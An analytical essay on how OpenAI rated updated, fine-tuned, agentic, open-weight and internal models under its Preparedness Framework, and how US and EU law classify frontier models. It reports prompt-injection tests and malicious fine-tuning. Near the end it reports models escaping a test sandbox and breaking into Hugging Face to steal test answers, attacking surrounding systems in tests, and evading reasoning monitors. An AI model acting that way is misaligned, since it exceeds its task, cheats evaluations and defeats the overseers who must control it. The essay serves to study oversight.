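A model has to pass at least two of the three tests to count as Critical, so once August Sol had failed two, the third, AAV, couldn't change its rating. But AAV was the only test on which July Sol had come close to the threshold. On the other two, August Sol achieved less than a fifth of the score needed. AAV would therefore have been the most useful test for finding out whether the update had made the model more dangerous.

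Whether a majority rule makes sense depends on what the tests measure. If all three are imperfect measures of one skill, such as designing new pathogens, requiring two passes reduces the chance that a fluke decides the rating. If they measure separate skills and one is enough to make a weapon much more dangerous, a model could excel at that skill and still be rated below Critical. The three tests cover proteins, DNA and virus shells, which are related but distinct. A very high score on any one would deserve investigation, even if the majority rule put the model below Critical.

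OpenAI reported scores on tests for the Critical threshold in biology only for Sol, yet concluded that neither Sol nor Luna was Critical. That inference is reasonable because Luna is smaller and usually weaker, but it doesn't follow automatically. Luna narrowly beat Sol on the tacit knowledge test, scoring 82.97% when OpenAI counted refusals as correct.

The flaw that led OpenAI to retire the protein test a month later, a clue that only one of the five candidates would bind, does not undermine the August result, since it would raise scores. OpenAI gives a model four attempts at each question and counts one success as enough. A model that knew there was one right answer and guessed at random each time would succeed with a probability of:

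1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.59

That is almost twice the 30% threshold. Sol scored 5.27%, so it evidently did not benefit much from the flaw.

OpenAI had also changed the thresholds since April, from 50% to 30% for the protein test and from 80% to 90% for the DNA test. Sol scored too low for this to matter, but a stronger model with a protein score of 40% would have been below the threshold in April and above it in August. When OpenAI reuses an old result, it should compare the old score with the current threshold rather than just repeat the old verdict.

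#### Cybersecurity

OpenAI tested hacking skills on "near-final, representative checkpoints" of both models, not the versions it launched. It explained that it had added no training designed to advance cyber capabilities between those checkpoints and launch.

Testing a near-final version is a reasonable way to avoid delaying a release, provided that the remaining training is minor. OpenAI's explanation is weakest where it relies on the word "designed", because general training in programming or long tasks could unintentionally improve a model's hacking ability. The framework's rule on updates covers *unexpected* gains, but OpenAI's assurance rules out only deliberate ones. Rerunning the quicker tests on the final models would have addressed this.

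The results support a High rating for Sol. It passed the thresholds on capture-the-flag and on CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can consistently find and exploit real flaws in web applications. On the cyber range, it completed 10 of the 12 scenarios for which OpenAI reported a result.

Luna's results were weaker. It passed capture-the-flag but fell below the High threshold on CVE-Bench, and it completed only 8 of 13 cyber range scenarios, compared with 10 for GPT-5.3-Codex and 9 for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5.5 Instant card that excelling on capture-the-flag, CVE-Bench and the cyber range was "necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating. August Luna did not meet that standard, but OpenAI treated it as High anyway. This was a cautious use of the July rating, and it required little extra work because the safeguards already existed.

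OpenAI was less cautious in ruling out the Critical level. It listed a test for that level, VulnLMP, in which a model searches for flaws in widely used software and tries to build working attacks, but gave no August result for it. Instead, it reasoned that the models' measured capabilities were similar to those of the July versions, which were below Critical.

Readers can't easily check that similarity. The cyber range table has columns for several older models but none for July Sol or July Luna. Sol's capture-the-flag score barely changed, but it was already near the maximum, so the test could not have shown a large improvement. OpenAI also listed three informational tests of more advanced skills but again gave no results.

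OpenAI concluded that the August version of GPT-5.6 Luna was below Critical because it resembled the July version. The July version's rating was itself based on Sol's failure in the most demanding test. There are no published results for any version of Luna on that test.

The conclusion is still probably correct, because the July models were only four weeks old, July Sol had failed to build a complete attack, and Luna was much worse than Sol at hacking. But this was the weakest of OpenAI's shortcuts, because it relied on a comparison that outsiders mostly couldn't see to justify reusing a rating below the threshold.

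#### Self-improvement and safeguards

OpenAI ran no self-improvement tests. It explained that August Sol had similar capabilities to July Sol "across several intelligence evaluations" and that it considered the model below High. It did not name those evaluations or give their scores, and it did not mention Luna in its explanation.

General intelligence tests are a fair first screen for the ability to do AI research, which requires reasoning, programming and planning, but they may miss a gain in a narrower skill, such as running machine-learning experiments for many hours. OpenAI had given a stronger reason for skipping the same tests on GPT-5.5 Instant, which was less capable than a main model rated below High. The August model was only similar to its predecessor, so the argument for skipping the tests depends on how far July Sol was from the threshold. OpenAI should have stated that distance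 in the update.

OpenAI reran its refusal tests on August Sol. On biology prompts about severe harm, the model avoided unsafe responses 95.4% of the time, compared with 94.3% for July Sol. On prompts about research with both peaceful and dangerous uses, the figure rose from 91.1% to 94.5%. On cybersecurity prompts, it rose from 98.1% to 99.9% for prompts from real use but fell from 99.8% to 98.2% for artificial ones. These results give OpenAI reasonable grounds for keeping the July safeguards, because refusals are the part most likely to change with training. OpenAI reused the monitoring and access controls around the model.

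### Updates without preparedness results

OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant twice between its release on 5 May and August. Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality* reports that the company announced improvements in style and quality in late May. Tech Dev Notes' *GPT-5.5 Instant Update* (2026) says the second update, on 24 June, made the model better at recognising users' goals, following complex instructions and giving local shopping results.

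OpenAI does not appear to have published a separate card or preparedness statement for either version. The GPT-5.6 update, which came ten weeks after the first revision and six weeks after the second, included safety scores for both but no preparedness results.

Under the framework's general test, OpenAI probably did not have to evaluate these updates for dangerous capabilities. It already treated GPT-5.5 Instant as High in biology and cybersecurity, and better formatting or shopping results were very unlikely to raise the model to Critical.

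Refusals are a greater concern. The scores that OpenAI published in August show that the model's behaviour changed considerably between versions, even though the announcements emphasised style and helpfulness:

| Test, with higher scores being safer | Original | May update | June update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 91.3% | 95.9% | 96.7% |
| Sexual content | 83.6% | 98.9% | 97.0% |
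| Gore | 60.4% | 79.7% | 82.7% |
| Self-harm, in simulated conversations | 83.9% | 85.2% | 96.7% |
| Hate | 100.0% | 100.0% | 96.5% |

Most of these changes were improvements, and OpenAI may have trained for them deliberately. They don't show how the updates affected answers to dangerous biology questions. Without monitors, the original GPT-5.5 Instant had done poorly on those questions, so a change in either direction would have been worth reporting. One line giving the new biology refusal score would have been enough, with no new capability tests.

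OpenAI documented the next family more promptly. *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* says the company trained those models with methods similar to Astra's. On 7 October 2026, about two weeks after their release, OpenAI published a separate report on new versions. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covers disallowed content, jailbreaks, health, factual errors and alignment, including whether the models obey restrictions and whether they deceive users.

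Those tests can't determine a preparedness rating, because a model can obey restrictions well and still be very good at hacking, or become more truthful without getting better at biology. For each Tracked Category, it is useful to know the current rating, which version OpenAI tested and, if it tested the September version, the reason for thinking the October version is no more capable.

### Fine-tuning a model for cybersecurity

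In August 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with further training. OpenAI explained in *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* that it wanted to improve the model at specialised tasks, such as finding unknown flaws and combining them into attacks. It also trained the model to refuse fewer risky requests that have legitimate defensive uses. OpenAI offers the model through Daybreak Red, a programme for authorised security research.

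OpenAI rated GPT-5.6-Cyber High in cybersecurity, the same level as Sol. But Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber responded to 95% of requests for advanced cybersecurity work during testing, while Sol responded to only 1.5%. Dangerous help is therefore far easier to get from GPT-5.6-Cyber.

In this case OpenAI could reasonably reuse the finding that Sol is High, but not all of Sol's safeguards. Sol's refusals limit what an untrusted user can do with it. GPT-5.6-Cyber has few such refusals, so its safety depends much more on who has access and how OpenAI monitors them. A Safeguards Report written for Sol would not adequately cover those access and monitoring controls.

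The framework's rule on unexpected gains does not cover the GPT-5.6-Cyber update, because OpenAI deliberately trained the model to be better at hacking. The model still needed tests under the general rule, because a version of Sol with extra training in building attacks could more plausibly become Critical than Sol could.

OpenAI released its successor, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November 2026. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) describes it as a version of GPT-6 Astra for vulnerability research. OpenAI published a separate system card, linked from its *GPT‑6 Cyber* page. It initially gave access only to selected Daybreak Red customers.

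OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) shows that Astra was already Critical when OpenAI released it in September, so fine-tuning did not make GPT-6 Cyber Critical. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) could give the opposite impression, because it notes that the rating was up from High for GPT-5.6-Cyber.

GPT-6 Cyber is much better at hacking than the previous generation. According to Bot Mutiny, it built working attacks for 948 Linux vulnerabilities, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol using the same supporting software. On ExploitGym, a test of turning known flaws into attacks, it scored 48.5%, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. These gains combine the effects of a better parent model and fine-tuning. To separate them, OpenAI would have to compare GPT-6 Cyber with its parent, Astra, under the same conditions.

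That comparison matters because Critical is the framework's highest level. If fine-tuning made GPT-6 Cyber twice as effective as Astra, the rating would stay the same, but OpenAI would still have to ask whether safeguards designed for Astra were strong enough.

### Gradual drift

OpenAI's virology test illustrates how small updates can add up unnoticed. The average expert scored 22.1%, and the 31% threshold is about what an expert at the 80th percentile would score.

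Suppose that OpenAI fully tests a model and it scores 20%. Four updates follow, each of which would raise the score by three points. These scores are invented, but the threshold is real:

| Version | Score | Gain over the previous version | Gain over the last fully tested version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | None | None |
| First update | 23% | 3 points | 3 points |
| Second update | 26% | 3 points | 6 points |
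| Third update | 29% | 3 points | 9 points |
| Fourth update | 32% | 3 points | 12 points |

The model has gone from slightly worse than the average expert to better than about four in five experts, and has crossed the threshold. If staff investigate only gains of at least five points over the previous version, they will never investigate this model, whereas measuring gains from the original version would lead them to investigate at the second update, before the model crosses the threshold.

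Random variation makes the small steps even harder to notice. The August update used 350 virology questions. For one attempt at each question, and treating the two sets of results as independent, the standard error of the difference between scores of 20% and 23% is about:

√[(0.20 × 0.80 + 0.23 × 0.77) ÷ 350] ≈ 0.031

A three-point gain is about the size of the standard error, so staff could honestly describe the two versions as performing similarly. The 12-point gain from the original to the fourth update is more than three and a half times the standard error, so it would be hard to dismiss as chance. Using the same questions for both versions or averaging repeated runs would reduce the error, but small gains would still be harder to detect than large ones.

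OpenAI would also catch the fourth update if it ran the virology test on it, because 32% is above 31%. Drift is dangerous mainly when OpenAI skips a test and relies on each version's similarity to the last. In August, OpenAI did this for the self-improvement tests and the Critical cybersecurity test, but it ran the virology test again.

OpenAI's plan to investigate any rise of 30 points in general biochemistry could have the same problem. If OpenAI reset the baseline with each release, two successive gains of 29 points would raise the score from GPT-5.4 Thinking's 31% to almost 89% without prompting an investigation. A fixed baseline would prevent this.

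Switching between measures can also hide drift. In May, OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 Instant's virology score with the 22.1% expert baseline, while in August it used the 31% threshold. A model that scored 25% would have been above the baseline but below the threshold, with no change in ability.

The remedy is to compare every update with the last fully tested version, using the same tests and thresholds. OpenAI roughly did this in August. For ordinary safety, it compared the new models with the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant, which they were replacing in ChatGPT. For preparedness, it compared them with the July versions of GPT-5.6, which it had assessed in a full system card.

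This is encouraging but doesn't establish a policy, because July Sol was both the last fully assessed version and the one immediately before August Sol. Those would be different versions only if OpenAI released several partially tested updates in a row. If OpenAI had revised Sol again in September and justified skipping the self-improvement tests by saying the new version was similar to August Sol, it would have been relying on a version it hadn't run those tests on either. The framework does not prohibit that. OpenAI could rule it out by naming the last fully tested version with each update and reporting its scores beside the new ones.

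## The same model under new conditions: agents, open weights and internal use

A preparedness result describes a model in a particular setting. OpenAI's testers choose which tools the model can use, and the Safeguards Report assumes that certain people will have access and certain monitors will be running. If OpenAI changes the setting, the old result may no longer apply, even if the model is the same. For example, a model that can explain how to download a virus's genome poses a different risk once it can also do the downloading.

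The framework's examples of covered deployments therefore include agents, open weights and customer fine-tuning. They affect capability and safeguards in different ways:

| Change | What the model can do | What happens to the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Tools, such as a browser | Find information and carry out steps itself | They have to cover actions as well as answers |
| Customer fine-tuning | Learn skills that a customer chooses | Training may weaken refusals, but OpenAI can still monitor use |
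| Open weights | Anything that users can train it or equip it to do | Users can train away refusals, and OpenAI can neither monitor use nor recall the model |
| Use inside OpenAI | Work with company code and research systems | Staff may run it without the safeguards on public products |

### Agents: Operator, deep research and ChatGPT agent

OpenAI released Operator, which controls a web browser, in January 2025, and deep research a few weeks later. Deep research beat the much larger GPT-4.5 on most preparedness tests. Unlike GPT-4.5, deep research was also a reasoning model, so its tools explain only part of the lead.

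OpenAI later switched the model in Operator from GPT-4o to o3. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) compares both versions with ChatGPT agent, which combined Operator's abilities with those of deep research. Several of the tests involve prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page.

| Test, with higher scores being safer | Operator with GPT-4o | Operator with o3 | ChatGPT agent |
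|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring irrelevant instructions on web pages | 82% | 89% | 95% |
| Not leaking data already in the conversation | 75% | 80% | 78% |
| Not fetching private data for an attacker | 58% | 75% | 67% |
| Refusing high-stakes financial tasks | 92% | 98% | 89% |
| Asking the user before acting, when it should | 90.8% | 92.1% | 91.0% |

Operator improved on all five product-safety tests when OpenAI switched it to o3. ChatGPT agent, a new model in the o3 family with more tools, did worse than the o3 version of Operator on four of them. Product-safety tests don't affect a preparedness rating, but these results show why OpenAI can't assume that an agent will behave like an earlier one built on a related model.

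OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025 and treated it as High in biology, a level it defined as being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could do this.

The standard tests showed little evidence of a large jump in capability. The agent did no better than earlier models at troubleshooting virology experiments. It had the best model score on repairing published laboratory protocols but trailed the median expert's 42%. On tacit laboratory knowledge, it beat the 80th-percentile expert's 63% but not the experts' consensus score of 80%. In cybersecurity, it performed much like o3 and remained below the High threshold.

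SecureBio found a clearer difference on tasks that require finding and combining many sources. It gave the agent ten very hard biology questions that depended on literature searches and that o3 usually got wrong. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. If the agent had a 15% chance on each question, it would get at least four right only about one time in 20, so luck is an unlikely explanation. However, SecureBio had picked questions that suited the agent's tools. On 15 hard virology questions, the agent failed just as o3 had.

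The agent also apparently changed during some of SecureBio's tests, a problem peculiar to testing a product, and began answering after about 15 seconds instead of carrying out long searches. It then scored below o3 on those questions, so the results probably understate what it could do.

OpenAI also asked seven biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with a version that rarely refused. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 on a scale of 1 to 10. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience, but that inexperienced users would still need practical skills and judgment. Some of its errors could have set a semi-experienced person back by months.

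OpenAI based the rating on the combined effect of several small improvements, which it reasoned could take a model over the High threshold because its earlier models were already on the cusp. This is a good way to handle gradual drift.

Web access makes such comparisons harder because an agent may find a test's answers online. One of o3's scores on laboratory protocols with browsing had been 43%, and OpenAI lowered it after removing more contaminated results. For capture-the-flag challenges, OpenAI focused on results without browsing. That better measures the model's own skill, but a real attacker would use the web. The most useful test of an agent would allow browsing and use problems with no published solutions.

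### Open weights: simulating an attacker

In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Anyone with enough computing power could train them to be more dangerous, so testing them only as released would have missed much of the risk. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to reach High capability in biology or cybersecurity, and whether releasing it would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models.

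*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI investigated these risks through "malicious fine-tuning", which means deliberately training a model to be as capable as possible in a dangerous field. For biology, the researchers collected tasks related to creating threats and used reinforcement learning to train gpt-oss on them, with access to a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve capture-the-flag challenges in an environment where it could write and run code.

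OpenAI then compared the fine-tuned models with closed models, including o3, and with other open-weight models. The fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse than o3, which was below High in both fields. gpt-oss might marginally increase the biological capabilities available in open models, but it did not substantially advance them. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored as well or nearly as well. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviewed the work and agreed that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High.

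This test was much more demanding than checking whether the released model refused dangerous questions. OpenAI also used its own training methods, which few attackers could match. But attackers can keep working on published weights for years and use better methods as they appear.

Falling short of o3 in biology also doesn't show that a model is far from the High threshold. A month earlier, OpenAI had described the models that preceded ChatGPT agent as on the cusp of High. If o3 was that close, a slightly weaker model would be close too. The size of the gap matters because later attackers might close a small one.

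The comparison with other open models has a different weakness, which is that small increases in danger can add up. Releasing a model adds little danger if a rival model already gives attackers the same help. But if each developer releases a model slightly better than the last, every release can look marginal while open models as a group become much more dangerous. OpenAI did not have to rely on this comparison alone, because gpt-oss had also stayed below High.

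OpenAI asked the evaluator METR to review its method. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, which went to OpenAI's researchers and the SAG. OpenAI deliberately kept the review narrow, accepting only recommendations that concerned drawing out dangerous capabilities or adding evaluations, were relevant to catastrophic risk, and were achievable within 14 business days using obtainable data. These limits would have excluded a long laboratory study with human participants, for instance.

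The fine-tuning experiments also covered only two of the three Tracked Categories, leaving out AI self-improvement. The omission probably mattered little for a model that trailed o3, since an attacker would also need a lot of computing power to turn skill at AI research into severe harm. Leaving out the category would be harder to justify for a much stronger open model.

### Fine-tuning: what OpenAI promised to test

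A company can offer fine-tuning without publishing weights. Customers upload examples, and the company trains a private version of the model for them. Stanford HAI, a research institute at Stanford University, describes an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to undermine the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo. After fine-tuning on only 10 examples, for less than $0.20, the model complied with a wide range of harmful requests. GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model, so this is weak evidence of what the same attack would cost on newer ones.

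The debate about OpenAI's promises is mostly about another kind of fine-tuning, which OpenAI does itself to find out how dangerous a model could become. Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI was supposed to fine-tune models for dangerous capabilities and test those versions with and without safeguards.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, praised that commitment in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*. He wrote that only OpenAI had committed to testing such task-specific versions, but that it was unclear from its public reports whether it was doing so. A commenter on the essay, who had been on an early dangerous-capabilities testing team, recalled arguing in 2022 that fine-tuning had to become an important part of the tests. Colleagues had agreed that it eventually would, and the commenter was sad that it still wasn't the norm almost three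 years later.

When OpenAI replaced the framework in April 2025, Adler objected that the new version no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. He accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", as Fortune (2025) reports, but was pleased overall that it had updated the framework. OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly to either criticism.

Adler is right about the explicit promise, but the objection is too broad as a description of version 2. OpenAI still has to consider tests when customer fine-tuning means an old report no longer applies, or when an update brings unexpectedly large gains. But those rules concern models that OpenAI or its customers will use, and they don't clearly require OpenAI to train a special version just to see how dangerous it could be.

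When OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent, it used extra training to stop the model refusing. Unlike the training of gpt-oss, this doesn't teach the model to be better at biology or hacking. OpenAI acknowledged in the ChatGPT agent card that additional fine-tuning could bring out more capability than its tests had found.

The gpt-oss study is therefore the clearest case of OpenAI doing what Adler wanted, and it came after OpenAI had dropped the explicit promise. OpenAI could defend testing closed models less aggressively, because outsiders can't turn a model into a specialist without fine-tuning it. That defence fails if someone steals the weights, and it is weak for any closed model that OpenAI lets customers fine-tune.

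In 2026, OpenAI began phasing out self-serve fine-tuning, saying that more advanced models had made it less necessary (Sawers, 2026, *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*). The change should also reduce the risk from customers training away refusals, though OpenAI did not give that as its reason.

### Models used only inside OpenAI

Employees can use a powerful model for months before the public sees it. They may connect it to the company's code, computing clusters and research tools, which few customers could do. OpenAI says a model with advanced hacking skills could cause severe harm in two ways. A malicious person could misuse it, or the model could take harmful actions that nobody authorised. In its account of preparing for Astra, OpenAI stressed that unauthorised actions are a danger during internal development as well as after release.

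An agent that only employees use is covered by Version 2 if it is significant and substantially advances the capability frontier. Suppose OpenAI gives its researchers an agent that designs and runs experiments across its computing clusters. If the agent is much better at AI research than anything OpenAI has built before, the company has to test it. An internal tool that uses the same model to sort bug reports would probably not count as a significant agent.

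OpenAI's publication promises may not cover an agent used only inside the company, so OpenAI could test the experiment-running agent, rate it High in self-improvement and publish nothing.

OpenAI has begun to report on internal use when it releases a model. The GPT-6.2 card has a section on the internal deployment of GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI had been using both models internally, with controls similar to those for outside users. Readers learned this only when the models came out, so they could not question the arrangements before staff started using the models.

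The card also identifies GPT-6.2 Astra as the first model OpenAI has deployed externally at the High level for AI self-improvement. That wording leaves open whether an earlier internal model reached High. Internal use matters most in this category, because a model that speeds up AI research can do so most directly inside an AI company. OpenAI wrote that it had strengthened its internal safety and security against misuse and unauthorised behaviour. Mowshowitz credited OpenAI for openly reporting the rating but doubted that the measures would be enough when it mattered most. One reason for doubt is that, in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its written reasoning.

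OpenAI has restricted a model before release. On 7 August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote that a significant number of Astra training and evaluation jobs were still on hold while it moved them to more secure systems. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August, four days before it designated Astra Critical.

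The break-in at Hugging Face in July showed how a model can be more dangerous in internal use than in a public product. According to Fortune (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model escaped from a locked-down test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident.

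OpenAI then built a test that recreated some of those conditions. The company gave models the hardest tasks from the same cybersecurity evaluation and checked whether they attacked the surrounding systems instead of solving the problem. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. No one could have predicted that difference from Sol's preparedness rating, because the rating measures what a model can do, not how often it exceeds its instructions.

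Several safety experts told Fortune that the models involved in the break-in appeared to have crossed the Critical threshold, but OpenAI still rated Sol High when it updated the model in August. Breaking into a single company is strong evidence of hacking ability, but one part of the definition of Critical requires working attacks on *many* well-defended systems. The incident comes closer to meeting the other part, which requires a model to devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

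A testing rule based on forecasts fails when the forecast is wrong, and in 2026 OpenAI admitted that it had underestimated an unreleased model. If a model is due for public release, pre-release tests can still catch the mistake. A model that stays inside the company may never go through those tests, and it may already have had access to tools and networks by the time anyone tests it.

The monitoring that OpenAI introduced after the break-in, for models of Sol capability or higher, relies less on such forecasts. The system inspects a model's internal activity at each token and passes suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If they find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. OpenAI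 estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

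## How the law and other developers draw the line

OpenAI can rewrite its Preparedness Framework, but it also has to obey laws that classify models by their own criteria, so a model that OpenAI doesn't consider frontier can still count as frontier under them. California, New York and the European Union all start from training compute, measured in operations (single steps of arithmetic).

### California

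California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The Act, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train.

The total includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification the developer later makes. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and then uses another 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning. Neither stage exceeds the threshold alone, but the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the finished model is a frontier model.

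A frontier developer has to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report must include basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the involvement of outside evaluators. Developers can put all this in a system card. OpenAI published the GPT-4o system card three months after it released the model, a delay that would now be illegal for any model above the compute threshold.

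The Act doesn't define "substantially modified" but requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they decide whether a model qualifies. OpenAI therefore still decides which updates count, but it must follow its published method and may not make materially misleading statements about whether it has.

California also sets a much lower threshold for catastrophe. Its law covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys more than $1 billion of property, if a frontier model contributes in one of several listed ways. If an AI system carried out a cyberattack by itself and did $5 billion of damage, the attack would qualify in California but fall far short of the hundreds of billions of dollars in the Preparedness Framework.

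The duty to publish covers only models a developer makes available to third parties. For models they use internally, large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their risk assessments, normally every three months. The Act exempts these summaries from California's public records law, so state officials may know about a dangerous internal model long before the public does.

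### New York

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, then signed an amendment replacing its text in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The reporting duties in the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) begin on 1 January 2027.

The new text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* classifies models almost exactly as California's law does. It sets the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, counts later training the same way, and also leaves developers to decide when a model is substantially modified. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, including when a large developer breaks its own framework.

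Under the New York State Senate's 2025 version, a model also counted as frontier if a developer distilled it from a frontier model and spent more than $5 million on the computation. The bill defined distillation as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". The clause would have covered many of the small models that companies now sell. The amendment removed it, perhaps to bring New York into line with California.

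### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model meets this test once its training compute passes 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The European Commission can also designate a model, whatever its compute.

A developer can contest the presumption, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) put the burden of proof on the developer, which should submit evidence such as benchmark results. It can't argue that its safeguards make the model safe, because the Commission regards safeguards as a way to manage systemic risk, not as evidence that the risk doesn't exist. The developer's duties continue while the Commission considers the case. The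 guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

These rules would have changed the argument about GPT-4.5. Under the EU procedure, OpenAI would have had to tell a regulator that the model was not frontier and provide evidence, and the regulator would have had to give reasons for its answer.

The Commission defines "model" broadly enough to cover updates. A model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run and includes anything the same developer does to it afterwards. If OpenAI fine-tunes one of its own systemic-risk models, the Commission treats the result as the same model, and OpenAI's duty to assess the risks continues.

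Under a separate rule, other companies that modify a model take on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the threshold is 10²⁶. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are currently this large. The rule does not apply to OpenAI's updates to its own models. Whether it applies to customers who fine-tune through OpenAI's service is less clear, because the Commission decides case by case who made the modification and may consider who controls the weights.

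#### The Code of Practice

Developers can meet their systemic-risk duties by following a voluntary code. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires them to assess a model fully before release and to send a Model Report to the AI Office, the EU's regulator for these models. This report is more detailed than a system card. For example, it must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can check how the developer interpreted the results.

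A developer has to update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for the model's safety. The Code's examples include material changes in:

- the model's capabilities, its propensities (how it tends to behave) or its affordances (what it has access to), whether through further training, new tools or more computation per answer
- how people use the model or build it into other systems
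- the quality of the evidence, such as the discovery of a better test

If the developer changed the model deliberately, it must finish the new assessment and the updated report before releasing the change. It may reuse the parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate.

This covers cases that the Preparedness Framework leaves uncertain. OpenAI published no safety results for GPT-5.4 Pro, which uses more computation for each answer than GPT-5.4 Thinking. If the pro setting materially changed the model's capabilities and undermined the existing safety case, the Code would call for an updated report. But that report would go to the AI Office, so the lack of a public card doesn't show whether OpenAI wrote an updated report.

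The Code also lets developers do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, gives the example of a company training Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models together. If the company shows that Opus, the largest, is safe and gives the other two similar safeguards, it has little left to do for them. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* adds that the comparison is based partly on benchmark performance, and that a model that qualifies can be exempt from independent outside evaluation. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the developer may not have to publish a summary of its report either.

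OpenAI used similar reasoning when it ruled out Critical hacking ability in GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna because the larger Sol had failed the test for it. The Code at least requires the developer to justify the comparison to the AI Office. But capability benchmarks alone can't justify it. GPT-5.5 Instant was less capable than the main GPT-5.5 model but gave dangerous biology answers far more often when OpenAI's monitors were off.

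### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI's May 2026 Frontier Governance Framework is both the framework California requires and a public summary of the one the EU Code requires. OpenAI wrote in the announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach.

The governance framework and the Preparedness Framework cover different models. OpenAI applies the governance framework to frontier models as California defines them and to systemic-risk models under EU law, so its scope depends on compute, while the Preparedness Framework's does not. A small model that is unexpectedly good at hacking could therefore fall under the Preparedness Framework alone, and a large model with no plausible chance of reaching a new capability level could fall under only the governance framework.

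The governance framework also covers different dangers from the Preparedness Framework. Its four risk categories are cyber offence, weapons (including nuclear and radiological ones), harmful manipulation, and loss of control. This returned manipulation to OpenAI's formal documents a year after the company dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI has not set capability tiers for manipulation, so GPT-4.5's record scores in persuasion games would still not trigger any safeguard. The company argues that monitoring after release is usually a better defence than testing before it.

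In cybersecurity and biology, the top two of the three tiers follow the definitions of High and Critical, in places word for word. A model's rating under one policy should therefore usually determine its rating under the other.

#### When OpenAI updates a report

OpenAI's rules for revisiting a model resemble the Code's, but they are looser in several places:

| Question | EU Code of Practice | OpenAI's governance framework |
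|---|---|---|
| Are lighter tests between full assessments compulsory? | Yes, at trigger points that the developer describes and justifies | OpenAI "may from time to time" run them |
| What sets them off? | For example time, training compute, user access or computation per answer | For example an updated model, or reason to believe that its risks have materially changed |
| What happens every six months to the most capable models? | The developer sends an updated report, unless an exception applies | OpenAI decides whether to update the report |
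| When is a lack of change an excuse? | If capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed | If capabilities have not materially changed |
| Does a coming release excuse an update? | Yes, if a more capable model is less than a month away | The same |
| Does similarity to a safe model excuse an update? | Yes, if it holds for every risk the developer has identified | Yes, by reference to the Code's criteria |

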